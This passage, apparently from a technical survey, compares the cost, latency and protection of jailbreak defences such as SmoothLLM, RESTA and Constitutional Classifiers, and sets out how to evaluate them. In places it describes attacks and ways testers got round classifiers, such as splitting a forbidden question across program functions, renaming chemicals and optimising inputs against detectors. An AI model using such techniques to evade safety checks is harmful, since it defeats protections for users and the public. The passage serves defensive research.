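Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the model in the price example wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider charged for them as output, an undefended request would cost $0.055 and ten copies would cost $0.55. Ten copies would still cost ten times as much as one, but the added cost per request would rise from 4.5 cents to almost 50 cents.

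Reasoning also changes the delay before the first word of the answer. At 25 milliseconds per token, a user of the undefended system already waits 125 seconds while the model reasons. Running ten copies on separate machines no longer multiplies the wait by a hundred, as it did in the table, but it can still add more seconds because reasoning varies greatly in length. If every length between 1,000 and 9,000 tokens is equally likely, the longest of ten averages about 8,300 tokens and takes 207 seconds, which is 82 seconds more than the average for a single copy. The defence would also have to hold back the answer until the vote, which adds about 10 seconds.

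Misspellings might lengthen the reasoning further if the model spends tokens working out what the user meant. The size of this effect is unclear because none of the published SmoothLLM timings discussed here come from reasoning models.

### Agents and actions that cannot be undone

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, for example to search the web, edit files or send emails. If a defence runs ten copies of a request and the model sends an email for each, the recipient gets ten emails. The defence therefore has to collect the proposed actions and take the vote before carrying out one of them.

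If a defence has copies of a model vote before every action with real effects, a task with 20 steps and ten copies per step takes 200 model calls. If 1% of calls are slow, the chance of at least one slow call rises from 18% without the defence to 87% with it. Letting the copies use tools that only look things up could avoid some of these votes, but it would multiply the number of searches and any fees for them.

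Returning a response to an altered copy of the request is also riskier for an agent than for a chatbot, because a misspelt address in a tool call can send a confidential file to a stranger, while in a draft letter it is only a nuisance. Generating the action again from the original request avoids this risk but requires another model call.

Poor caching also adds more computation for agents. Suppose an agent's context, meaning all the text the model has to take into account, starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each of the following 19 steps. With caching, the undefended model processes each token once, or 21,000 input tokens in total. If the defence makes ten newly altered copies of the whole context at every step, the model processes 2.3 million input tokens, about 110 times as many, even though it receives only ten times as many queries. Keeping the same ten altered copies throughout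 the task and adding only the new text to each would reduce this to about ten times as many tokens.

### Reconciling the published running times

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM took 3.54 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.16 seconds with ten, using insertions on Vicuna and an Nvidia A100. Five times as many copies took only 18% longer. In the July 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SmoothLLM made Llama 3.1 8B about six times slower. The two sets of tests differed in several ways:

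| | Robey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and card | Vicuna 13B on an A100 | Llama 3.1 8B on an A6000 |
| Copies | 2 to 10 | not stated, probably about 6 |
| Arrangement | one batch | apparently one after another |
| Length of each response | probably at most 100 tokens | about 500 tokens |
| Time | 3.54 s with two copies, 4.16 s with ten | 12.48 s undefended, 75.18 s defended |

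The released SmoothLLM code processes up to 64 copies of the prompt in one batch, limits output to 100 tokens by default, and uses a keyword judge, which takes almost no time. If the timing tests used these settings, they measured short responses generated in parallel on a lightly loaded GPU.

Robey and colleagues do not give a time for the undefended model. Linear extrapolation from their figures suggests about 3.5 seconds for a single copy, so ten copies would take about 20% longer than one. For Llama 2 on an A6000, swaps took 3.30 seconds with two copies and 4.36 with ten, and the same method gives an increase of almost 40% from one copy to ten. Both estimates are rough, and an undefended model might often finish sooner because it would not have to wait for the longest response in a batch.

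Zhang and colleagues measured every model with and without the defence, on ordinary chat requests from Open Assistant:

| Model | Output tokens | Seconds | Energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 454 → 2,719 | 25.2 → 150.1 | 2.2 → 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 360 → 2,194 | 22.1 → 134.7 | 4.2 → 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 504 → 3,016 | 12.5 → 75.2 | 3.0 → 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 436 → 2,627 | 12.3 → 74.8 | 2.6 → 15.4 |
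| Phi-3.5-Mini | 568 → 3,420 | 19.5 → 118.3 | 2.5 → 14.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 355 → 2,125 | 8.0 → 46.7 | 2.0 → 11.7 |

The paper gives the rise in latency and energy for Llama 3.1 as more than 400%, but both rose about sixfold, which is an increase of about 500%. For each model, tokens, time and energy rose by roughly the same factor. Llama 3.1's time per output token stayed at 25 milliseconds and its average power at about 240 watts, as expected if the card generated about six responses in sequence. Batching them would have shortened the time per token considerably.

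The results are therefore compatible. Robey and colleagues' ten copies would probably have taken about 35 seconds if run one after another. The Llama 3.1 model used by Zhang and colleagues might have generated six responses in a batch in little more time than the longest of them took. Zhang and colleagues caution that their absolute figures depend on batch size, cache reuse and other details of the serving system.

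Li and colleagues timed sequential and batched queries on an A100, though they were comparing competing defences with their own. Ten SmoothLLM copies added 2,000 milliseconds in sequence and 500 in a batch. Erase-and-check with 20 versions added 4,200 milliseconds in sequence and 880 in a batch. Batching thus made the defences four to five times faster, which supports the explanation above.

The absolute times look too short for a chatbot that gives full answers. Ten copies took 2,000 milliseconds, or 200 milliseconds each. If Li and colleagues timed Llama 2 7B, the only open model in their main tests, an A100 could generate at most about 30 tokens in that time. Their token counts allow for more than 130 output tokens per copy, so the timing tests probably used shorter responses.

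The energy figures are easier to apply to a whole service, as long as the service also runs the copies in sequence. SmoothLLM added 14.9 kilojoules per request on Llama 3.1, or about 4.1 watt-hours. A million requests a day would add roughly 4,100 kilowatt-hours a day. Batching should reduce the energy per token, because the card loads the parameters less often, but none of these papers measures by how much.

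### Whether the attacker pays more

Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. By default, GCG tests 512 candidate strings in each of 500 rounds, so producing one attack string takes 256,000 queries. SmoothLLM usually needs no more than 20 queries to defend against it. The attack therefore takes 12,800 times as many queries as a defence that uses 20, and 128,000 times as many as one that uses two. These ratios are about four and five orders of magnitude, whereas Robey and colleagues report a difference of five to six.

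The queries also differ in how long they take. GCG mostly scores candidate strings without generating an answer, so each query is quick. One attack takes about 90 minutes on an A100, or 21 milliseconds per query, while a batch of ten SmoothLLM copies takes 4.16 seconds, or 416 milliseconds per copy. Creating the attack therefore takes about 1,300 times as long as defending against it once.

An attacker needs computation only to create an attack string, however, while the defence adds computation to every request. With ten copies, a service that receives a million requests a day makes nine million extra queries, the same number as 35 GCG attacks. Based on the estimate of 3.5 seconds for a single copy, the extra queries take as much A100 time as about 130 attacks if the copies run in otherwise idle batches, or about 5,800 if they run in sequence.

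If 1,000 of the million requests were attacks and each attacker ran a separate GCG search, the attackers would make 256 million queries, 28 times as many as the defence adds, and the argument would hold by number of queries. But an attacker can send one successful string many times or publish it for others to use. Attackers can also run the search on a small open model and try the result on a larger one, as in the tests where some strings made for Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5. Each search query then takes less computation than each extra copy the defender runs on the larger model.

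The comparison is worse for the defender when the attacks are fluent. Xu and colleagues note that attacks that work on whole prompts need fewer queries and less computation per attempt than attacks that search token by token. PAIR, for example, is designed to succeed within about twenty queries. Against a service that uses ten copies, twenty queries produce 200 model responses. The attacker also has to run a model that writes the prompts, but the defence multiplies the service's work on each attempt by ten. Someone who only wanted to overload the service could exploit this multiplication with harmless requests.

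The amount spent per harmful response prevented is more useful to an operator than the attacker's costs. In the example of a million requests a day, ten copies add $45,000. If 237 of the 1,000 attacks would have succeeded without a defence, and SmoothLLM stopped all of them, the operator would pay about $190 per harmful response prevented. If it stopped only half, the operator would pay about $380.

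## Designs that lower the cost

The estimate of about $190 per harmful response prevented is based on ten complete answers for every request. A defence can often use fewer copies of each request, copy only some requests, or use only a few words of each response. Each of these savings has a drawback, and a trained classifier that reads the request once may still be cheaper.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

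With ten copies and ties counted as harmless, five harmless labels decide the vote. If the defence sends the copies one at a time and stops once the vote is decided, most ordinary requests take five queries, and the verdict is the same as with ten. The average is 5.6 queries if each response has a 90% chance of a harmless label. It rises to 8.3 if the chance is 50%, because close votes need more queries.

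This saving depends on the judge. A keyword judge labels every response except a refusal as harmful, so an ordinary request needs six "harmful" labels before the vote is settled. The difference between judges is larger with two copies. If the judge recognises harmful content, the defence can stop after one harmless response. Most ordinary requests then take a single query, but they take two with a keyword judge.

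Sending the copies one at a time makes the user wait. At the speeds used earlier, five 400-token responses in a row take about 50 seconds, while ten responses on separate machines take 14. An operator could instead start all ten together and cancel the rest once five harmless responses have arrived. If the lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 600 tokens, the fifth response finishes after about 10 seconds. By then the model has generated 86% of the text that ten full responses would contain, so this saves time but little computation. The user also tends to receive a shorter response, because it comes from the first five to finish, which average 309 tokens against 400 for all ten.

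Sending the queries in two batches of five is a better compromise. If each response to an ordinary request has a 2% chance of being labelled harmful, 90% of these requests need only the first batch, and the average is 5.5 queries per request. The wait for the longest of five responses is about 13 seconds. The 10% of requests that need the second batch take about twice as long.

### Stopping before the vote is settled

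A defence can save more queries if it accepts a small chance of reaching a different verdict from the one the full set of queries would give. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each result, the test compares how likely the results so far would be if the request were an attack with how likely they would be if it were ordinary.

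Suppose the model refuses 60% of the altered copies of an attack and 5% of the altered copies of an ordinary request. A refusal is then 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the request is an attack, and an answer is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 times as likely. The defence multiplies these factors together as the results arrive. To keep false alarms to at most about 1% and missed attacks to about 5%, it refuses the request once the product reaches 0.95/0.01 = 95, and answers the original request once the product falls to 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. The test ends after two copies if the model refuses both, because the product is then 144, and after four copies if it answers them all, because the product is then 0.03.

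Under these assumptions, 81% of ordinary requests pass after four copies, and the average is about five copies. A defence with a fixed number of copies would need eight, with a threshold of three refusals, to keep both error rates within the same limits. The ordinary ten-copy vote would stop only 83% of these attacks, mainly because its threshold is higher.

The test's weakness is that its assumed refusal rates may be wrong. If the model refuses only 20% of the copies of some attack, it will answer the first four copies 41% of the time, and the defence will then answer the attack. The test also treats the copies as independent, so it overstates the evidence when several paraphrases are nearly identical.

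### Querying repeatedly only when a first check is suspicious

An operator can also run a cheap check on every request and send the copies only when that check raises a suspicion. The average cost per request is then

average cost = A + c + s × V

where A is the cost of answering the original request, c is the cost of the first check, s is the share of requests that it passes on, and V is the cost of the vote. In the earlier price example, A is $0.005 and ten copies cost $0.05. If the first check costs $0.0001 and passes on 10% of requests, the average is about $0.010, compared with $0.055 when every request goes to a vote. Most users also avoid the wait.

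The first check limits how many attacks the system can stop. If it forwards 90% of attacks to the vote and the vote stops 95% of those, the system stops 85.5% of attacks. Adding more copies to the vote could raise this to 90% at most. Using two stages also reduces false alarms. If the check forwards 10% of ordinary requests and the vote refuses 3% of those, the system refuses only 0.3% of ordinary requests.

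The first check therefore has to detect the attacks that the operator wants the vote to stop. A perplexity filter is a poor choice. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, found that such a filter could detect every GCG attack on Vicuna while rejecting fewer than 1% of their ordinary prompts. Against PAIR and a third attack, any threshold that caught most attacks rejected at least as large a share of ordinary prompts as of attacks. With this filter as the first check, the attacks that reached the vote would mostly be gibberish ones that the filter could have stopped alone. The average cost would also be about $0.027 on traffic like the chat requests in the July 2026 comparison, 43 to 45% of which the filter refused.

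The best evidence that staged checking works comes from classifiers rather than altered copies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier that costs about three times as much to run. The first classifier can flag many harmless conversations because only the second decides whether to refuse.

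This system cost 5.4 times less than a single large classifier of the previous generation. A newer version of the large classifier accounted for a threefold saving, and the staging contributed a further factor of about 1.8. The formula gives a relative cost of one third plus one tenth, or 0.43, which is a slightly larger saving from staging of 2.3 times.

The staging did not obviously weaken the protection. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the systems found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the staged system, and two in 226,000 queries against the single classifier. The two rates are almost identical, but with so few vulnerabilities a large difference could easily go unnoticed. But those in the staged system took less time to find, 33 hours on average.

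Attackers can target the first check. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for models that accept images as well as text, against attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A detector scores each input. The system answers low-scoring inputs normally, refuses high-scoring ones, and adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt before answering those in between.

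In the ordinary tests, fewer than 1% of harmful inputs had a detector score low enough to bypass this defence. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the defence reduced the success rate of image attacks from 58% to 26%. When the attacker also optimised the input to lower the detector's score, the rate rose to 47%, which undid about two thirds of the reduction. Training a more robust detector lowered the rate to 41%.

### Judging only the beginning of each response

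A model usually shows within a few words whether it will refuse. If the defence needs only to count refusals, it can stop each copy after about 20 tokens and then answer the original request. In the earlier example of a 500-token request and a 400-token answer, with ten copies on separate machines, the figures would be:

| Arrangement | Cost | First word | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $0.005 | 0.1 s | 10 s |
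| Ten full copies, then a new answer | $0.055 | 14 s | 24 s |
| Ten 20-token beginnings, then a new answer | $0.017 | 0.7 s | 11 s |

The delay almost disappears, but the request still costs more than three times as much as it would without a defence. The model must read every altered copy in full, and this now accounts for $0.010 of the $0.012 that the copies cost. With a 20,000-token document, reading makes up an even larger share of the cost, and shortening the responses cuts the total by only 8%.

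The saving is just as small for a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, unless the defence can predict from the reasoning whether the model will refuse.

A 20-token beginning is too short for a judge that looks for harmful content, since the harmful details usually come later. An attacker could also try to exploit the cut-off by asking the model to apologise first and then answer anyway. This fails against a defence that counts refusals, because it would count those responses as refusals and refuse the request. The trick does work against SmoothLLM's original last step if the defence completes one of these responses and sends it to the user.

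A classifier that assesses the response throughout generation does not need a fixed cut-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate, after every token, whether the complete response will be harmful. The service can show the answer as the main model writes it and stop when the estimate crosses a threshold, though users may already have read some harmful text by then. During Anthropic's tests, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one attack initially look like a complete success.

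### RESTA, or voting inside the model

Hase and colleagues take the idea of a short beginning further. Their defence, Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation (RESTA), needs neither a judge nor a second model. It alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and votes on each word of the response rather than on whole responses. The procedure has four steps:

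1. The model converts the request into embeddings, and the defence makes k copies with random noise added to the user's part. Hase and colleagues used ten copies.
2. From each noisy copy, the model predicts the next token of the response.
3. The most frequent prediction becomes the next token, and the defence appends it to every copy.
4. After l tokens, 20 in the experiments, the defence drops the noisy copies. The model continues from the original request and the 20 tokens already written.

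If the first 20 tokens form a refusal, the model will usually continue refusing, even though the prompt again contains the intact attack. If they begin a normal answer, the model writes the rest with the user's exact words in the prompt.

Hase and colleagues tried noise in all directions, but their best results against PAIR came from "hard directional" noise, which changes each embedding's length but not its direction. The idea is that the direction carries much of the meaning. The table shows results for Vicuna 13B in per cent, with σ as the strength of this noise. AlpacaEval here measures how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a stored reference answer.

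| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies, swaps at 10% | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not given | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | not given | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

At σ = 0.4, RESTA protected better against PAIR than SmoothLLM did and barely reduced the quality of ordinary answers. But an operator has to choose one setting for all requests. At σ = 1.0, which gave the best protection against both attacks, the IFEval score fell by almost 20 points, to only 3.5 points above SmoothLLM's. The beginning of a response may determine whether the model follows an instruction about format or language, which could explain why noise in the first 20 tokens lowers this score so much.

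Hase and colleagues also tested a third attack, which builds on a hand-written template and finds the rest of the prompt by random search. On Vicuna, RESTA with a different kind of noise cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 44%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 68%. On Llama 2, both defences cut it from 69% to zero. The SmoothLLM figures for this attack come from *JailbreakBench*, so that comparison is less direct than the others. All the attack prompts were fixed in advance, and none targeted RESTA.

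Hase and colleagues also ran a test that separates the effect of the noise from that of the token vote. When they kept the vote but changed characters instead of embeddings, GCG succeeded 44% of the time and AlpacaEval fell to 47.5%. That score is far higher than SmoothLLM's, so much of the gain in answer quality probably comes from returning to the original request after 20 tokens. The size of this effect is uncertain because the character changes were also milder than in the SmoothLLM test.

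Hase and colleagues report no running times. For a 400-token answer, the model predicts 200 tokens for the first 20 positions, ten for each, and 380 for the rest. The total of 580 is 45% more than without a defence, whereas ten full SmoothLLM responses need 4,000. The model also reads the user's text 11 times. Users can see each word as soon as the vote has chosen it, but the copies have to generate each token together, preferably in one batch.

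Developers who rent a model through an ordinary programming interface (API) cannot use RESTA, because these interfaces accept text and do not give access to a request's embeddings.

### Checks that read the request once

A single-pass check inspects a request or response once instead of querying the main model repeatedly. In SecurityLingua, a recent example by Li and colleagues, a small model estimates the probability that each word of a request belongs to the user's real intention and keeps the words that score above 0.5. It shortens one long role-play about a detective novel to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". The system adds this summary to the main model's instructions. The main model also receives the full request and can still refuse or answer it. Li and colleagues trained the small model on 221,000 requests, slightly more than half of them harmless.

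They compared it with SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and a trained jailbreak detector, using the same four attacks on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. SecurityLingua added 25 milliseconds per request, against 500 for SmoothLLM in a batch. The attack success rates and clean performance were as follows. Accuracy and refusals are averages for GPT-4 over four tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Refusals |
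|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 69.7% | not given |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 69.3% | 3.8% |
| Trained detector | 5 to 6% | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 72.0% | 0% |

SmoothLLM's average depends heavily on the random-search attack on GPT-4, which succeeded 56% of the time against it. Leaving out that combination of attack and model for every defence lowers SmoothLLM's average to about 3% and the trained detector's to 4%, while SecurityLingua's stays at about 1%. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that an ordinary detector protects better than SmoothLLM, but it shows that the detector damages answers much less.

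The GSM8K accuracy result looks unreliable, because undefended GPT-4 scored only 50.5% on these school mathematics problems, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% in the July 2026 comparison. On the other three tests, SmoothLLM lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average and SecurityLingua raised it by less than one point. Li and colleagues were also testing their own method, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

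In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B, SmoothLLM raised the average success rate of nine attacks from 23.7% to 30.3%. They also tested a wider range of single-pass checks. WildGuard lowered the average to 14.3% when it read only the request and to 15.8% when it also read the response. GuardReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it judges a request, had the lowest average, 13.5%, but it was among the slowest and needed the most memory.

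Without the multi-turn attack that caused most of this rise, the average attack success rate is 23.0% with SmoothLLM, 23.8% with no defence, and about 14% with WildGuard reading the request. SmoothLLM still gave almost no protection against this mixture of attacks, although it matched WildGuard on GCG, which succeeded 2% of the time against either. Neither kind of defence worked well against X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, which succeeded 85% of the time against SmoothLLM and 96% against WildGuard reading the request.

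Hase and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3, a downloadable classifier from Meta, on the prompts and responses from the same attacks on Vicuna. It caught 79 of the 80 successful GCG attacks, 55 of the 69 successful PAIR attacks and all 89 successful random-search attacks. Blocking those responses would have reduced PAIR's success rate to about 17%, lower than with RESTA at any strength in the table. Hase and colleagues give false-positive rates of 50% and above, but these apparently count failed attacks that Llama Guard flagged, so they do not measure how often it would block ordinary requests.

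The defence by Zhang and colleagues for models that read images shows roughly how much delay a detector adds. It raised the average time per input from 0.74 to 0.87 seconds (17.6%) on their smallest model and from 2.86 to 3.13 seconds (9.4%) on their largest. These figures include the time taken by the extra examples that the defence adds to some prompts. The percentages would probably be smaller for longer answers, because the detector's work does not increase with the length of the answer. The tests did not include SmoothLLM.

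### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed figures from a commercial service are for Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. They use a language model to generate example conversations from the rules, then add variety with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They use these examples to train one classifier for requests and another for responses.

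Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Their automated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 900% for ten SmoothLLM copies. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

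This low rate of false alarms required further development and a narrow subject. An earlier prototype, which withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by paid testers, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The improved method refused about 1.74% when its constitution covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. False alarms also increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

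Testers later found ways around the first generation. Some split a forbidden question across the functions of a program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace chemical names with harmless words, so that a classifier that checked only the response did not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced a classifier that checks the response together with the request, which increased the compute needed for the checks by about 50%.

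The two-stage design and linear probes recovered this cost. A probe calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes, and converts the sum into a probability of harm, so running it adds almost no computation. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. This system costs one-fortieth as much to run as the single classifier that reads requests and responses together. In a trial alongside the service, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

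Cunningham and colleagues measure this saving against their earlier classifier, not an undefended model. If the first generation still added 23.7%, the more compute-intensive classifier would have added about 36%, and a fortieth of that is about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models they protected had changed.

Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight test questions. Neither paper tested SmoothLLM or any other multi-query defence, and Anthropic evaluated its own product in both. The refusal rates are also hard to compare with SmoothLLM's, because a weapons classifier is not designed to flag most of the sensitive questions in a general safety test.

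### The case for repeated queries, and the reply

A multi-query defence needs no training. A developer can add SmoothLLM to a rented model in an afternoon, without labelled attacks or access to the model's internals. The defence relies on the main model's refusals, so it covers every subject the model refuses and follows any change in the model's policy. It also needs no memory for a second model. Wang and colleagues measured almost no extra memory use for SmoothLLM, while some classifiers needed a lot.

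Unlike the trained checks described above, some multi-query defences, such as erase-and-check, have a formal guarantee that covers even attack strings nobody has invented yet. The evidence for Constitutional Classifiers is that many skilled people tried to defeat them and mostly failed, although experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes.

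Developers can download WildGuard or Llama Guard already trained, which reduces the advantage probes have in training. Custom training matters mainly for unusual rules or new kinds of attack. A separate classifier only has to read text, so it can run beside a rented model, whereas a probe needs access to the main model's internals.

The guarantees mostly concern attacks that add a string of characters, not fluent attacks, and a perplexity filter often catches such strings in one pass. The DistilBERT version of erase-and-check uses a trained classifier to inspect the shortened requests, so the extra queries add a guarantee to the classifier but don't replace it.

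## Measuring the overhead before deployment

Published figures cannot tell an operator what a multi-query defence will cost on a particular service. When Wang and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it apparently added about half a second per response or less. In the July 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it added 63 seconds on a Llama model of the same size. Hardware, batching and response length probably explain most of this gap, but neither paper states N. An operator therefore has to measure the overhead on their own model, machines and traffic, which takes six steps:

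1. Record every setting of the undefended and the defended system, and change nothing between them except the defence.
2. Check the judge against human labels.
3. Choose N, q and the aggregation rule on one set of attacks, and measure attack success on another.
4. Send the same harmless requests to both systems, compare the answers pair by pair, and count false alarms separately.
5. Replay real traffic at a realistic rate, recording tokens, memory, energy and waiting times.
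6. Repeat the test with a single-pass check that costs no more, and let people who know how each defence works attack it.

### Settings that change the result

Two teams that both report testing SmoothLLM may have run quite different defences. The PandaGuard toolkit makes three copies by default, Li and colleagues used ten, and Robey and colleagues took their main attack success rates from the best of 30 combinations of N and q. If ties count as harmless, PandaGuard's three copies are no safer than two. A report should therefore state N, q, the kind of alteration, the aggregation rule, the treatment of ties, the judge, and which response the user receives.

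The defended and undefended models also need the same limit on output length. The released SmoothLLM code stops each response at 100 tokens by default. Comparing it with an undefended model that writes 400 tokens would make the defence look much faster than it is.

The exact model version matters because a defence cannot prevent attacks that the model already resists. Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 41.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. The operator needs a new baseline whenever the provider updates the model.

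Most models' answers vary from one run to the next. Running the undefended system twice on the same requests shows how many answers change without any defence.

### Checking the judge

An automated judge's errors can be larger than the effect of the defence. Xu and colleagues compared the attack success rates given by automated judges with those given by human experts on 300 labelled items. A language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict differed from the experts by 11.7 percentage points, Llama Guard by 8.3, and a panel of several model agents by only 0.3. However, Llama Guard was 47 times faster than the panel and used one-eighteenth of the tokens.

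This difference can hide errors that cancel out. If a judge misses 20 harmful responses and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is correct even though 40 responses are mislabelled. The operator should count both kinds of error.

Xu and colleagues found that judges often relied on superficial cues such as the word "sure" and misclassified harmful content inside fiction. Multi-query defences also produce confused replies to misspelt requests, so the human-labelled sample should include responses from the defended system. For their main results, Xu and colleagues used two automated judges and asked people to settle disagreements. An operator could do the same, as long as neither judge is also used in the defence, because the test would then miss the same harmful responses that the defence missed.

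### Separate attacks for tuning and reporting

Choosing the best of many settings makes a defence look better than it is, even if nobody intends this. Suppose 30 settings all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the operator tests each on 50 attacks. If the chance errors are independent, the best setting will show a rate of about 2.5% on average. Testing that setting again on new attacks would, on average, give the true rate of 10%.

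The two sets should contain different harmful requests, because attack strings for the same request are too similar to count as new. Keeping one kind of attack entirely for the final test also helps.

Public test sets may be poor choices for that final test, since developers may have trained their models on them. Xu and colleagues mainly used HarmBench, a public set, but also wrote new harmful requests that overlapped little with it. An attack called LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench but succeeded on 74% of the new requests. The new set seems to have had only 50 requests, but the difference is too large to be chance. Most other results changed less.

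One attempt per request is often too few. Xu and colleagues generated ten PAIR prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, and for nine of the questions some prompts worked and others failed. The number of requests also matters, because even if none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence.

### Comparing answers in pairs

An operator can detect a smaller loss of quality by giving both systems the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the undefended system answers correctly, c the number that only the defended system answers correctly, and n the total. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

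√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose n = 1,000, b = 60 and c = 30, and accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The formula gives a standard error of 0.94 points and a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to −1.1 points, which is good evidence of a loss. If the operator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −6.6 to +0.6 points and the result would look inconclusive.

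Letters, essays and code have no single right answer. For these, people can compare the two responses without knowing which system wrote which, and the operator can calculate an interval from their preferences in the same way. The operator should leave out tests on which the undefended model does little better than guessing, because they cannot show a loss.

Benchmarks should supplement a sample of the service's own traffic, not replace it. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in English, for example. Random character changes may do more damage in Chinese, where a single character often carries the meaning of a whole word.

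### How many harmless requests to test

Measuring a defence's false-alarm rate takes many more requests than measuring its accuracy. The service in the earlier example, with one attack per thousand requests, needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a defence achieves this takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. With 250 requests, about the size of the harmless part of XSTest, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% even if the test produced no false alarms.

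Both systems should receive the same requests so that the operator can subtract the model's own refusals. Ordinary and sensitive requests need separate totals because defences can rank differently on them. Of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested, one version of SelfDefend flagged the most sensitive requests from OR-Bench (22.1%), but GradientCuff flagged the most ordinary requests from AlpacaEval (8.3%).

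### Waiting time, memory and load

The average added delay may not match what any user experiences. Suppose a lightweight check sends 10% of requests to a vote, which adds 14 seconds. The average added delay is 1.4 seconds, but 90% of requests take no longer than before and the rest take 14 seconds longer. Reporting the median and the 99th percentile (the time that 99% of requests do not exceed) shows both groups. Only ten of 1,000 requests lie beyond the 99th percentile, so a stable estimate of it needs 10,000 requests or more.

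The operator should report these figures separately for the first token and for the complete answer, because a vote can delay the first token much more than it delays the complete answer.

Refused requests need separate timing figures, because a refusal takes little time to write. Wang and colleagues found a negative delay for some checks that read the request before the model answers, because the model didn't answer the attacks they blocked. A defence that wrongly refused many harmless requests would also look fast on average.

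Another problem is leaving refusals out of the averages without saying so. Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter raised the average output of Llama 3.1 from 504 to 544 tokens, but in their refusal tests on the same dataset, the filter fully refused 43% of requests. Including those refusals should have lowered the average, so it probably covers only the requests that passed the filter.

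Tests on an idle machine also hide the effect of queues. In the simplest queueing model, a query takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as it would on an idle machine, where u is the share of capacity in use. If a service uses 8% of its capacity, this factor is 1.09. Sending each query ten times raises the load to 80% and the factor to 5, and if traffic then grows by a quarter, the queue grows without limit. To measure the loss of throughput, the operator should replay recorded traffic with its original bursts, with and without the defence, and speed it up until the 99th percentile of response time exceeds the longest acceptable wait. The loss is the difference between the rates at which the two systems reach this point.

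Peak memory use may not show how much space the copies' key-value caches take up, because many serving programs reserve most of a graphics card's memory when they start. The number of requests that fit on the card at once is a better measure.

The operator should state whether the energy figure covers only the graphics card or the whole server, and divide it by the number of requests the service completed.

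### The Security Cube measures

Xu and colleagues published a standard set of definitions, called Security Cube, in May 2026. They measure a defence in three ways:

- **Defence success rate** is (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. (This α is not the earlier chance that an attack fails on one copy.) A value of 1 means that the defence stops every attack that used to succeed.
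- **Change in utility** is the score on ordinary tasks with the defence minus the score without it.
- **Overhead** is the increase in tokens, time and memory, each calculated as the defended figure minus the undefended one.

They tested five defences, none of which queries the main model on several altered copies. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the prompt. Llama Guard checks text with a separate model, and Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activations. Aligner uses a second model to rewrite responses, and CircuitBreaker retrains the main model. The success rates below are simple averages over the 13 attacks:

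| Defence | Success rate, Llama 3 8B | Success rate, Mistral 7B | Added tokens | Added memory | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
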